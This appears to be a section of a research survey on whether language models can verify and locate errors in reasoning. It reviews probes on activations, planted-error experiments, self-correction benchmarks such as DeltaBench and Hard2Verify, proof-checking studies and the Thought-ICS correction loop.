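Checking a step takes little work when the step includes the evidence for it. A model can check "96 × 1.2 = 115.20" with one multiplication, and it can check the claim that the price started at £96 by applying the two changes to £96, which gives £92.16. Steps such as "so there are 84 possible arrangements" or "no shorter solution exists" include no evidence, so the checker has to do the counting or searching itself. Larger steps are also harder to check, because the checker has to redo the work they skip.

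Models often solve the problem again even when they might not need to. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models as both solvers and checkers, and found that checkers tended to write their own solution and compare the answers. On hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer. Checkers recognised correct answers more often on easier problems, but their success at rejecting wrong answers had no clear relation to difficulty and depended more on which model had written the answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models make fewer obvious slips and carry an early mistake through consistently, so the mistake becomes visible far from where it began.

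For older models, checking a solution was often no easier than producing one. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) questions whether arguments from computational complexity apply to language models. It tested GPT-4 on formal tasks where a program could judge both the solutions and the critiques. Letting GPT-4 check its own solutions made the results worse in almost every domain.

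Later evidence is more favourable to checking, though the standards differ. Pandit and colleagues had three strong models of 2025 check their own solutions to recent competition problems. Each model judged a consistently higher share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they conclude that checking tends to be easier. This standard is low, because a checker that approved every step would match the share written correctly without any skill. Chandak and colleagues, by contrast, found that checking and solving accuracy were close on MMLU-Pro and hard maths, with smaller models worse at checking. Their standard is strict, because a model had to accept the right option and reject every wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options with 95% accuracy, independently, would get only about 60% of the questions entirely right, which is the accumulation problem again.

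## Planted errors and internal probes: do models register errors they do not report?

A model that fails to name a faulty step may have no information that the step is wrong, or it may have the information and not act on it. The first problem calls for a stronger model or outside help, while a different prompt or some extra training might solve the second. Scores on annotated traces can't separate the two, because they depend only on what the model writes. Researchers have therefore examined models' internal activity and planted the same error in different places to see whether the response changes.

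### What a probe measures

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. To build one for errors, they collect traces labelled right or wrong, record the activations $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen point, and fit weights $\mathbf{w}$ and a constant $b$ in

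$$P(\text{error} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong trace gets a higher error score than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A successful probe shows that a model represents information, but not that the model uses it for prediction (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). For example, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a model had output the wrong value out of about 50 candidates. The probe identified the right value 73.9% of the time.

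A probe may also be detecting the difficulty of the problem rather than the error. If most wrong traces come from hard problems, it can score well this way even if the activations contain no information about the error itself.

### Starting a calculation too early

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on grade-school math problems generated by a program. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school with several film studios. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small, so nearly all mistakes are in the reasoning.

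The most common mistake is to start on a quantity too early. Each sentence of a solution begins by naming the quantity it will compute, and the model sometimes names one before working out its inputs. It can't delete the name, so the solution goes wrong.

Ye and colleagues placed a probe just after a quantity's name to predict whether the quantity was ready to compute. The probe was right 99% of the time over all quantities, but on the model's actual first mistakes, it correctly predicted that the quantity was not ready only about 60% of the time. This is still evidence that the model often registers its mistake, but the 99% figure is a poor guide to how many mistakes the probe would catch. The probe can use only the model's representation of the problem, and the model probably makes most of its mistakes where that representation is confused.

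Ye and colleagues then used the probe for a form of backtracking they call "retry upon regret". Whenever the probe flagged a sentence, the model went back to the end of the previous one and sampled a new continuation, with at most ten retries per solution. On problems needing 23 operations, longer than any in training, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector gave a much larger gain. They describe this as the difference between 99% and 100% detection, but on the model's real mistakes, the probe's detection is probably closer to 60%.

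Changing the training data worked better. At the start of each solution sentence, with a probability of up to 50%, the program inserted a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a marker for going back. Models trained on this data solved about 95% of the same problems, although they had seen fewer problems because the solutions were longer. Models trained with an insertion rate of 20% still made few mistakes, going back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

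Adding such data later, through light fine-tuning that adjusts few weights, worked much less well than including it from the start. Ye and colleagues conclude that models learn to detect errors with almost no extra training, but that correcting them is a separate skill. This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 claim. However, they detected errors with a trained probe, and a model that could not report its own errors would still need one.

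### Probes on larger models

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. On 200 new maths problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.953, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.674. The model's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. Probes for four other models scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems. The study also covers models of up to 72 billion parameters, but probes for the largest ones were tested only by cross-validation on 100 problems.

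The probe did little to improve answers. Picking the answer with the lowest error score out of 12 per problem gave 62% accuracy for the 3B model, against 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. For a 7B model, the probe did slightly worse than a random pick. Shifting activations along the probe's direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, and copying activations from correct traces into new attempts mostly lowered accuracy. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

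Differences in problem difficulty may explain some of these results. The 0.953 score comes from comparing traces from different problems, while choosing among answers to one problem removes any difference in difficulty. A probe that does well at the first task and poorly at the second may mostly be recognising hard problems. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong traces on the same problem. Wrong traces did score higher, but each model had only 13 to 24 suitable problems, and the difference was small for one of the four models. They also report a score of 0.787 from the first step alone, before any error appears in the text, which looks more like a prediction of failure than a record of a particular mistake. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) similarly reports that a probe on an 8B reasoning model could predict whether the next intermediate answer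 would be correct, before the model had written it.

Planting errors controls for difficulty, because the same problem can appear with and without the error. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong values into earlier steps of arithmetic problems, for instance by adding one to a result or multiplying it by ten. In models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes scored above 0.98 at detecting the altered contexts, and above 0.91 on types of error they had not been trained on.

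The same probes did no better than chance at predicting whether the error would spoil the final answer, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53. This result is less secure than the first because the models solved under a third of the unaltered problems in normal use, and the errors lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, which left few spoiled answers to predict. Having the model rewrite the altered step made the probe fire much less often but didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that many of the wrong answers had another cause.

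None of these results shows that a probe can locate a natural error in a long trace. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled new continuations from points along each wrong trace to find the step after which the model almost never recovered, defined as the first step from which the success rate stays at or below 10% at every later point they tested. This step can differ from the first error, since a model may recover from an early error.

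Their probe scored 0.81 at detecting wrong traces for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. They also compared probes for locating the error with a rule that always guesses the same fraction of the way through a trace. On the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. On the 8B model, the one probe they tested did worse than the rule every time.

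The activations may still encode where a failure begins. The average of five probes beat the rule in one of two set-ups, and Subhnil and colleagues think noisy labels are the main limit, since they estimated each success rate from only 4 to 16 continuations. So far, there is good evidence that activations help predict failure, but very little that they reveal where a natural failure begins.

### A correct sum that arrives too late

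To find out whether a model uses what it has computed, researchers have to change its activations and see whether the output changes. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) did this with four small models and very simple arithmetic problems. A typical solution says that 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples, and the model has to say whether the solution is valid. The experimenters planted errors in the sum, the final answer, or both.

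When only one number was wrong, the models detected the error with accuracy ranging from about 60% for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 99% for its maths-trained version. When both numbers were wrong in the same way ("5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples"), Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12% and the other models also had great difficulty, even though all four could complete the sum correctly every time.

Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the check to a few components, which they call consistency heads, in the lower and middle layers. These heads respond to whether the digits of the two numbers match, so they miss an error that appears in both. Replacing the activations of six such heads was enough to change the verdicts. A probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, after most of the checking had taken place.

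They then copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B into layer 1, which made the correct sum available to the check. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by around 81%, presumably meaning percentage points. This is much stronger evidence than a probe result that the model contained the correct sum but did not use it in the check. It also suggests that Yuan and colleagues' interventions may have failed because they tried to repair a whole line of reasoning, which is a larger task than moving one fact to where a check needs it. The result covers only additions of two single digits, in models that had to answer immediately. A model that wrote out the sum again before judging it would have the right result in its text, where every layer could use it.

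### The same error in the model's turn and the user's turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) looked for knowledge that models have but don't use by comparing their replies, without examining activations. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the model answered 2 when the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, but ended its turn without correcting the error when its own reply already contained that statement.

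The test has three sets: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school solutions with planted reasoning errors, and 448 harder solutions containing errors that other models had really made. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}.$$

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn and 20% in its own would have a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. It was 62.8% on problems outside mathematics, including logical deduction and object tracking from BIG-Bench Mistake. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

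Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 56.7% right answers to 90.2%, almost level with the related reasoning model R1. Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off went from 4.5% to 79.3%. The models could therefore correct most of these errors but often didn't do so unprompted. Every sample contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

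Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the medians in two large sets of reasoning-model traces were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76%. The model got better at correcting mathematical errors even though over 98% of those traces were not mathematical, which suggests that it had learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more maths.

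This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning could not teach correction. The models' earlier training may explain the difference. Llama's original training text probably included many corrections, so fine-tuning could bring out an ability the model already had, while Ye and colleagues had trained their models only on error-free solutions.

"Blind spot" may be a misleading name, though, because the effect could have little to do with a model recognising its own work. The model has to reply to an error in the user's turn, but it can naturally stop after an error at the end of its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of whose text it is from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

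### Altered chains of thought

A later experiment varied who wrote the reasoning while keeping its position fixed. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of four large open reasoning models and asked the models whether anyone had changed it. Half of the traces were unaltered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was usually only modestly above 50%, and often not significantly above it, even when the experimenters had deleted the second half of the trace. When the models were not warned that changes were possible, they did no better than chance.

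The models detected changes about as well when the reasoning in their own slot came from another model as when they had written it themselves. This supports the idea that position matters more than authorship in Tsui's experiment.

To test localization, Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of change had been made and asked them to locate it. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in fewer than 10%. The low scores are only weak evidence about errors, because a paraphrased step can be correct. The inserted steps are closer to errors, but they were easy to spot because they were unrelated to the problem. In a related detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but did not follow logically.

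### Planted errors and natural ones

Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The bound may be slightly too high, since a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck.

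The low figure makes sense, since whatever caused a model's own error can mislead it again. A planted error often comes from a program or another model, and the experimenter may have chosen it because the right answer is obvious. Testing a planted error in two positions can show that a model doesn't always use what it knows, but not what share of its ordinary mistakes happen for that reason.

Tests on natural errors are also biased, because they use only the errors left in a finished answer and omit those the model fixed while writing. A fairer estimate would count both. It would also compare how often the model succeeds when shown the remaining errors with how often it succeeds on a fresh attempt at the same problems.

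## Tests of models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models check and restart their own work as they write, so they should be better at finding errors than the chat models that the 2023 claim was based on. Their advantage depends on what they check. They do well on short solutions by weaker models and less well on proofs by models of similar strength. Early reasoning models did no better than chat models on long chains of thought.

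### Short solutions by weaker models

The solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps. When Zheng and colleagues tested models on them in late 2024, o1-mini averaged an F1 of 87.9 and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. The gap grew from 14 points on grade-school problems to 29 on Omni-MATH, where o1-mini located 74.8% of the errors and accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, averaged 71.5 with a majority vote over eight answers per solution, but 49.1 with a single answer, well below GPT-4o. Voting made it better at both locating errors and accepting correct solutions, so its single answers were probably inconsistent rather than biased in one direction.

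Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, ran four much newer commercial models on the same test. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.9, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.7, Claude Opus 5 scored 84.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.8. Small models have improved a great deal. Qwen3-4B, an open reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, scored 74.3 without any training as a checker. None of these models matched o1-mini's 2024 score.

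The 2026 models are probably not worse than o1-mini at checking grade-school and olympiad solutions. Their lower scores may partly reflect different prompts, since Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had the models label every step and used one prompt layout for five different tests. Errors in the ProcessBench labels may also lower the scores. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect checker would score about 90.

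In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a person checked 180 responses that GPT-5.6 Sol had flagged as containing a wrong step and agreed that all of them did. This also suggests that the model is better than its score of 79.8, though the evidence is weaker than a blind test because the person saw the model's verdicts first.

ProcessBench no longer separates strong checkers well. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the human labels in PRM800K, and it scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, within two points of Claude Sonnet 5. But the two models were 20 points apart on whole solutions to recent olympiad problems.

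### When a model repairs its own mistake

A first-error label works well for a short solution because the model rarely revises earlier steps, but reasoning models do so constantly. Suppose a reasoning model is asked for the starting price of an item that rises by 20%, then falls by 20% and ends at £96. It writes that the changes cancel out, so the price started at £96, and builds on this for a page. Then it tests £96, gets £92.16, starts again and reaches the right answer of £100.

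The claim that the changes cancel is the first error under the ProcessBench definition. *OPV* accepts a step that a later one accurately revises, so under its rule the trace contains no error. Now suppose the second attempt has a division error and ends at £98. The first false statement is still on the first page, but it is unrelated to the wrong answer. Backtracking to it would discard the sound method that the model found later.

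Abandoned lines of reasoning also mislead automatic checkers. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gave a strong model whole chains of thought along with the correct solutions and asked it to identify the errors. The checker often flagged errors in branches that the reasoning model had already abandoned, rather than in the derivation that produced the final answer.

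False alarms can also spread through a long trace. The checking tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) marks later steps as suspect if they depend on a step it has rejected. In one trace, it rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers because it had looked up a similar but different claim, and it then flagged 18 steps in a row. A person could clear all 18 by checking one statement.

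### DeltaBench

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, avoided choosing a single error per trace. Their test set, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The traces cover maths, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens.

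He and colleagues split each trace into steps at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group the steps into sections, each covering one sub-task such as analysing the problem or verifying a result. A trace has 16 sections on average and up to 53. Annotators with master's or doctoral degrees marked whether each section contained an error and, if so, the step where it began. They also marked whether the section helped to reach the right answer, tried a new strategy, or contained a reflection, where the model re-examines its work.

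The models had to list every faulty section. For each trace, precision is the share of listed sections that are faulty, recall is the share of faulty sections that the model listed, and F1 is their harmonic mean. The table below gives the averages that He and colleagues calculated over all traces, so its F1 isn't the harmonic mean of the precision and recall columns. ProcessBench uses a different F1, which is shown for comparison where Zheng and colleagues or Pandit and colleagues report it.

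| Model | Precision | Recall | DeltaBench F1 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 37.4 | 57.2 | 40.8 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4 | 49.9 | 37.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 32.5 | 36.5 | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 35.0 | 30.3 | 29.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.7 | 29.2 | 28.4 | – |
| o1-preview | 30.6 | 27.9 | 27.0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 29.4 | 28.2 | 26.4 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 25.7 | 24.9 | 5.1 |
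| o1-mini | 22.9 | 22.9 | 19.9 | 87.9 |

All the models scored low. GPT-4 Turbo, an ordinary chat model, scored best, but it missed over 40% of the faulty sections, and most of the sections it flagged as faulty were sound. Reasoning models had no advantage, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as the related chat model, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 27.3.

DeltaBench's ranking of models is more doubtful than its low scores. Llama-3.1-8B was nearly the worst model on ProcessBench and o1-mini was the best, yet Llama beat o1-mini on DeltaBench. Llama's main fault on ProcessBench was rejecting correct solutions. This lowers its score less on DeltaBench, because He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces that were likely to contain errors. Marking every section as faulty can also score fairly well. In a trace with 16 sections, two of them faulty, it would give an F1 of 22, above o1-mini's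 average.

o1-mini's low recall is harder to explain. It may have ignored mistakes that the trace later repaired, or stopped after reporting one serious error. If so, the score partly reflects a different idea of what to report. DeltaBench is good evidence that models of early 2025 could not list the errors in a long trace, but poor evidence that reasoning training made them worse at it.

The critics scored much lower on traces of 4,000–7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000–3,000. Process reward models had lower scores overall, but their scores varied less with length, probably because they score one section at a time. Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising a bad strategy. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors.

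Process reward models seem more useful when they are used only to narrow down where to look for errors. He and colleagues ranked each trace's sections by score and examined the lowest five. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, these contained 83% of the faulty sections they could have contained, which is at most five per trace. Five sections picked at random from a trace of 16 would contain about 31% on average, if no more than five were faulty.

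### Checking one's own chain

All three reasoning models that wrote the DeltaBench traces were worse at finding errors in their own traces than in the others'. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, at 36%. He et al. conclude that self-critique is a fundamental weakness. But a model's own traces contain different errors from the others', and R1's may be harder for any model to find.

Pandit and colleagues provide a better comparison because they had several models check the same solutions to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's errors were therefore hard to find in general, so its low score on them is not evidence that it is especially bad at finding its own mistakes.

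However, some evidence suggests that models are more lenient with their own work. Gemini accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. A model may find its own way of arguing easier to follow, which would make it more likely to approve sound steps and possibly faulty ones too.

### Reflection after the first answer

A reasoning model could be poor at reporting errors on request and still correct them as it works. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined this with eight open reasoning models, from 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of competition-style maths problems. Each model produced 3,427 reasoning chains. Another model marked each point where a chain reached a candidate answer, and human checkers judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The paper counted all the text between one candidate answer and the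 next as a reflection.

More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. Usually, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how effective reflection is, because most first answers were probably right, at least on the easier sets, and left nothing to correct. A better measure would be the share of wrong first answers that end up right. If a model's first answers are right 75% of the time and reflection raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, reflection corrects a net 12% of the wrong answers, which is still a small share but six times the 2% figure.

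Kang and colleagues also start counting only at the first candidate answer, so they miss corrections made before it. If a model drops a wrong formula halfway through a derivation, that correction would appear in this study only as a better first answer. The finding therefore applies to rechecking after the first answer. The models did less of this on harder problems, where there was the most to correct.

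He and colleagues counted reflections anywhere in a trace and judged 67.8% of them useless because they did not lead to the right answer. Nearly a third therefore helped, a much larger share than Kang and colleagues found. Their definition of reflection was broader, and the DeltaBench traces were selected because they probably contained errors, so there was more to correct.

Kang and colleagues tested what reflection contributes during training by fine-tuning two chat models on reasoning traces cut off at the first, second or a later candidate answer, up to the sixth. The training sets for the different cutoffs all had the same number of tokens. Models trained on traces with six candidate answers scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

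This seems to conflict with Tsui's result that fine-tuning on reasoning traces made a model much better at correcting errors in its own reply. But Tsui planted most of those errors, and rechecking probably helps less with errors that a model has just made itself.

Kang and colleagues stopped the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared. This cut token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy only slightly, by at most 2.9%, which is about as much as reflection had added.

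### Competition proofs by strong models

The solutions in ProcessBench come from open models of 2024, and most have a short final answer that a checker can work out independently. Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify to be harder to check, using solutions from newer models and problems that mostly ask for a proof or another open-ended response. The 80 problems come from ten mathematical competitions held in 2024 or later. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in the 200 solutions that were kept. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

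The table gives the balanced F1 for locating the first error. In the "direct" condition, the model only had to name the step with that error. In the other condition, it had to judge every step, and the first one it rejected counted as its answer.

| Model | Direct | Judging every step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| o4-mini | 57.6 | 53.4 |
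| o3 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K2 (chat model) | 31.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 (chat model) | 21.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (chat model) | 16.4 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat model) | 2.5 | 7.3 |

Reasoning models have a clear advantage here, although some smaller ones, such as Qwen3-32B at 26.8, scored below Kimi K2. The chat models scored far lower than on ProcessBench, with Llama 3.3 falling from 58.0 to 2.5 and Qwen2.5-72B from 61.2 to 16.4. They marked nearly every step as correct. In one case, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B approved a step in which Gemini claimed a general identity after proving it at a single point.

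Judging every step helped GPT-5 and Gemini but hurt most of the weaker models. Pandit and colleagues suggest that this makes a model look more closely at each step, which helps only if the model can judge a single step well. More thinking also helped, with gpt-oss-120B's score for judging individual steps rising from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest.

Taking a majority vote over several quick judgments hardly helped gpt-oss-20B. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* also reports that voting did little to make models reject more faulty solutions. Voting removes random mistakes but not a bias toward approval that affects every vote. It helped QwQ-32B-Preview a lot on ProcessBench, perhaps because many of that model's mistakes were random.

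Newer models show little sign of being better at judging whether a Hard2Verify solution contains any error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracies on correct and faulty solutions. They report 86.0 for Claude Fable 5.1, 85.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.1 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 81.0 for Claude Opus 5, compared with 89.7 for GPT-5 in the original tests. The two sets of tests again used different prompts, and prompts can matter a great deal. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a better prompt alone brought the open model Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging competition proofs.

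### University-level proofs

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by language models at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying examinations. Experts with doctoral-level training read each proof to the end and separated recoverable errors, such as slips in notation, from fatal ones that destroy the argument. They recorded the first fatal error, because an earlier minor slip often does not affect whether the proof holds. Long reasoning traces present the same difficulty when a model makes a mistake and later repairs it.

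Each model had to judge whether the proof was valid and explain its judgment. A second model then compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, including where they had found the errors. Its decisions matched human experts' decisions 96.7% of the time. The table gives percentages of proofs.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
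|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5 | 66.9 | 51.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8 | 63.1 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

The best models rejected an invalid proof for the right reasons only slightly more than half the time. Models that wrote proofs well did not always check them well. Claude Opus 4.8 had the second-highest score for writing undergraduate-level proofs, but it accepted over 60% of the invalid ones.

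Since 2023, the more common failure has changed from misdiagnosing errors to missing them. In MR-GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo missed only 8% of the flawed solutions but misdiagnosed another 45%. GPT-5.5 accepted 27% of the invalid university-level proofs and rejected 18% with a faulty explanation. Every model in the table missed errors more often than it misdiagnosed them.

The design of the tests explains part of this change. Kong and colleagues selected proofs on which another model's repeated verdicts had disagreed, so the errors were unusually easy to overlook. They also graded the whole explanation, which is more lenient than requiring an exact step number. Even so, strong models that detect a fatal flaw now usually seem able to describe it correctly.

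*LeanPRM* also tests whether models can locate the first error in a proof exactly, using 200 proofs written by Claude models. The labels come from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The model that wrote each proof paired every sentence with a formal step, and the first step that failed for a mathematical reason counted as the first error. All later steps also counted as wrong, so to label a whole proof correctly, a checker had to find the first error or recognise that there was none. Claude Opus 5 labelled 80.3% of the proofs correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 78.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 75.3% and Claude Sonnet 5 71.7%.

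These labels are less certain than the use of Lean might suggest, because a correct sentence can be paired with a badly written formal step. In an audit of the wider collection, Claude Opus 5 checked 30 cases from each of the two largest classes of mathematical error, and in 13 of each 30 it judged the step labeled faulty to be sound. In one round of testing, all four models also got the same 26 benchmark proofs wrong. Some of those labels may be wrong, in which case the models did better than their scores indicate.

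Even experts' error labels are incomplete for research-level proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which referees had found 24 errors. Its scoring allows that a model may find a real error the referees missed.

### Where the gap has narrowed

The gap has narrowed so much for short maths solutions that flaws in the labels may now matter as much as flaws in the checkers. On competition and university-level proofs, the best reasoning models do far better than the chat models of 2024, but they still miss many invalid arguments. DeltaBench found no sign of improvement on traces of several thousand tokens, but the newest models it tested were from the start of 2025. The later test in *ReasoningLens* (2026) uses long traces with planted errors, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

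Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. On DeltaBench, GPT-4 Turbo scored 42 to 46 on programming, science and general reasoning and 38 on maths, so there is no reason to think maths is unusually easy to check. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools, Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but located the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

No localization scores appear to be available yet for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

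## Self-correction loops in which the model locates its own error

Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts), which Samanta and colleagues published in February 2026, is a loop in which a model detects, locates and corrects its own errors. The researchers ran it first with an oracle judging each answer and then with the model judging its own, so the results help identify which stage fails.

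### How Thought-ICS works

One model does all the reasoning, and a simple program controls the loop:

1. The model writes a single thought and ends it with a marker. The program adds this thought to the prompt and asks for the next one, until the model gives an answer or reaches 100 thoughts.
2. Either the oracle or the model judges whether the answer is right.
3. If the verdict is "wrong", the model reads its thoughts as a numbered list and names the first one that contains a serious error, or answers 0 if it finds none.
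4. The program deletes the named thought and everything after it.
5. The model continues from the thoughts that remain, and the loop returns to the verdict.

The loop ends when the answer passes the check, when the model finds no error in an answer that failed the check, or when the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds.

The eight models have between 3 and 120 billion parameters. Six are Llama and Qwen chat models from 2024, and the other two are GPT-OSS reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2025. Three of the six benchmarks are competition maths (AMC, AIME and the hardest level of MATH). The other three are arithmetic word problems (MathQA), common-sense questions (CSQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Samanta and colleagues used 100 problems from each benchmark except AMC, which has 40.

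Token-ICS is a similar loop, run for comparison on ordinary chains of thought. The model has to quote the faulty passage, and the program searches for the quotation to decide where to cut. If it finds no match, the model starts again from the question.

### Results with an oracle's verdicts

The oracle tells the model that its answer is wrong but not where the error is. Samanta and colleagues report that accuracy with these verdicts is 20% to 40% higher than with an ordinary chain of thought. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the five benchmarks other than MathQA, calculated from the scores they published.

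| Model | Ordinary chain of thought | Thought by thought, uncorrected | Corrected, oracle's verdicts | Corrected, own verdicts | Own verdicts, with return to first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 45.5 | 22.6 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1 | 41.7 | 65.5 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 25.8 | 51.3 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44.4 | 47.9 | 67.0 | 48.2 | 48.2 |
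| GPT-OSS 20B | 44.0 | 64.2 | 78.3 | 57.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.0 | 61.5 | 77.3 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.2 | 56.9 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.5 | 67.8 | 81.7 | 63.8 | 71.5 |

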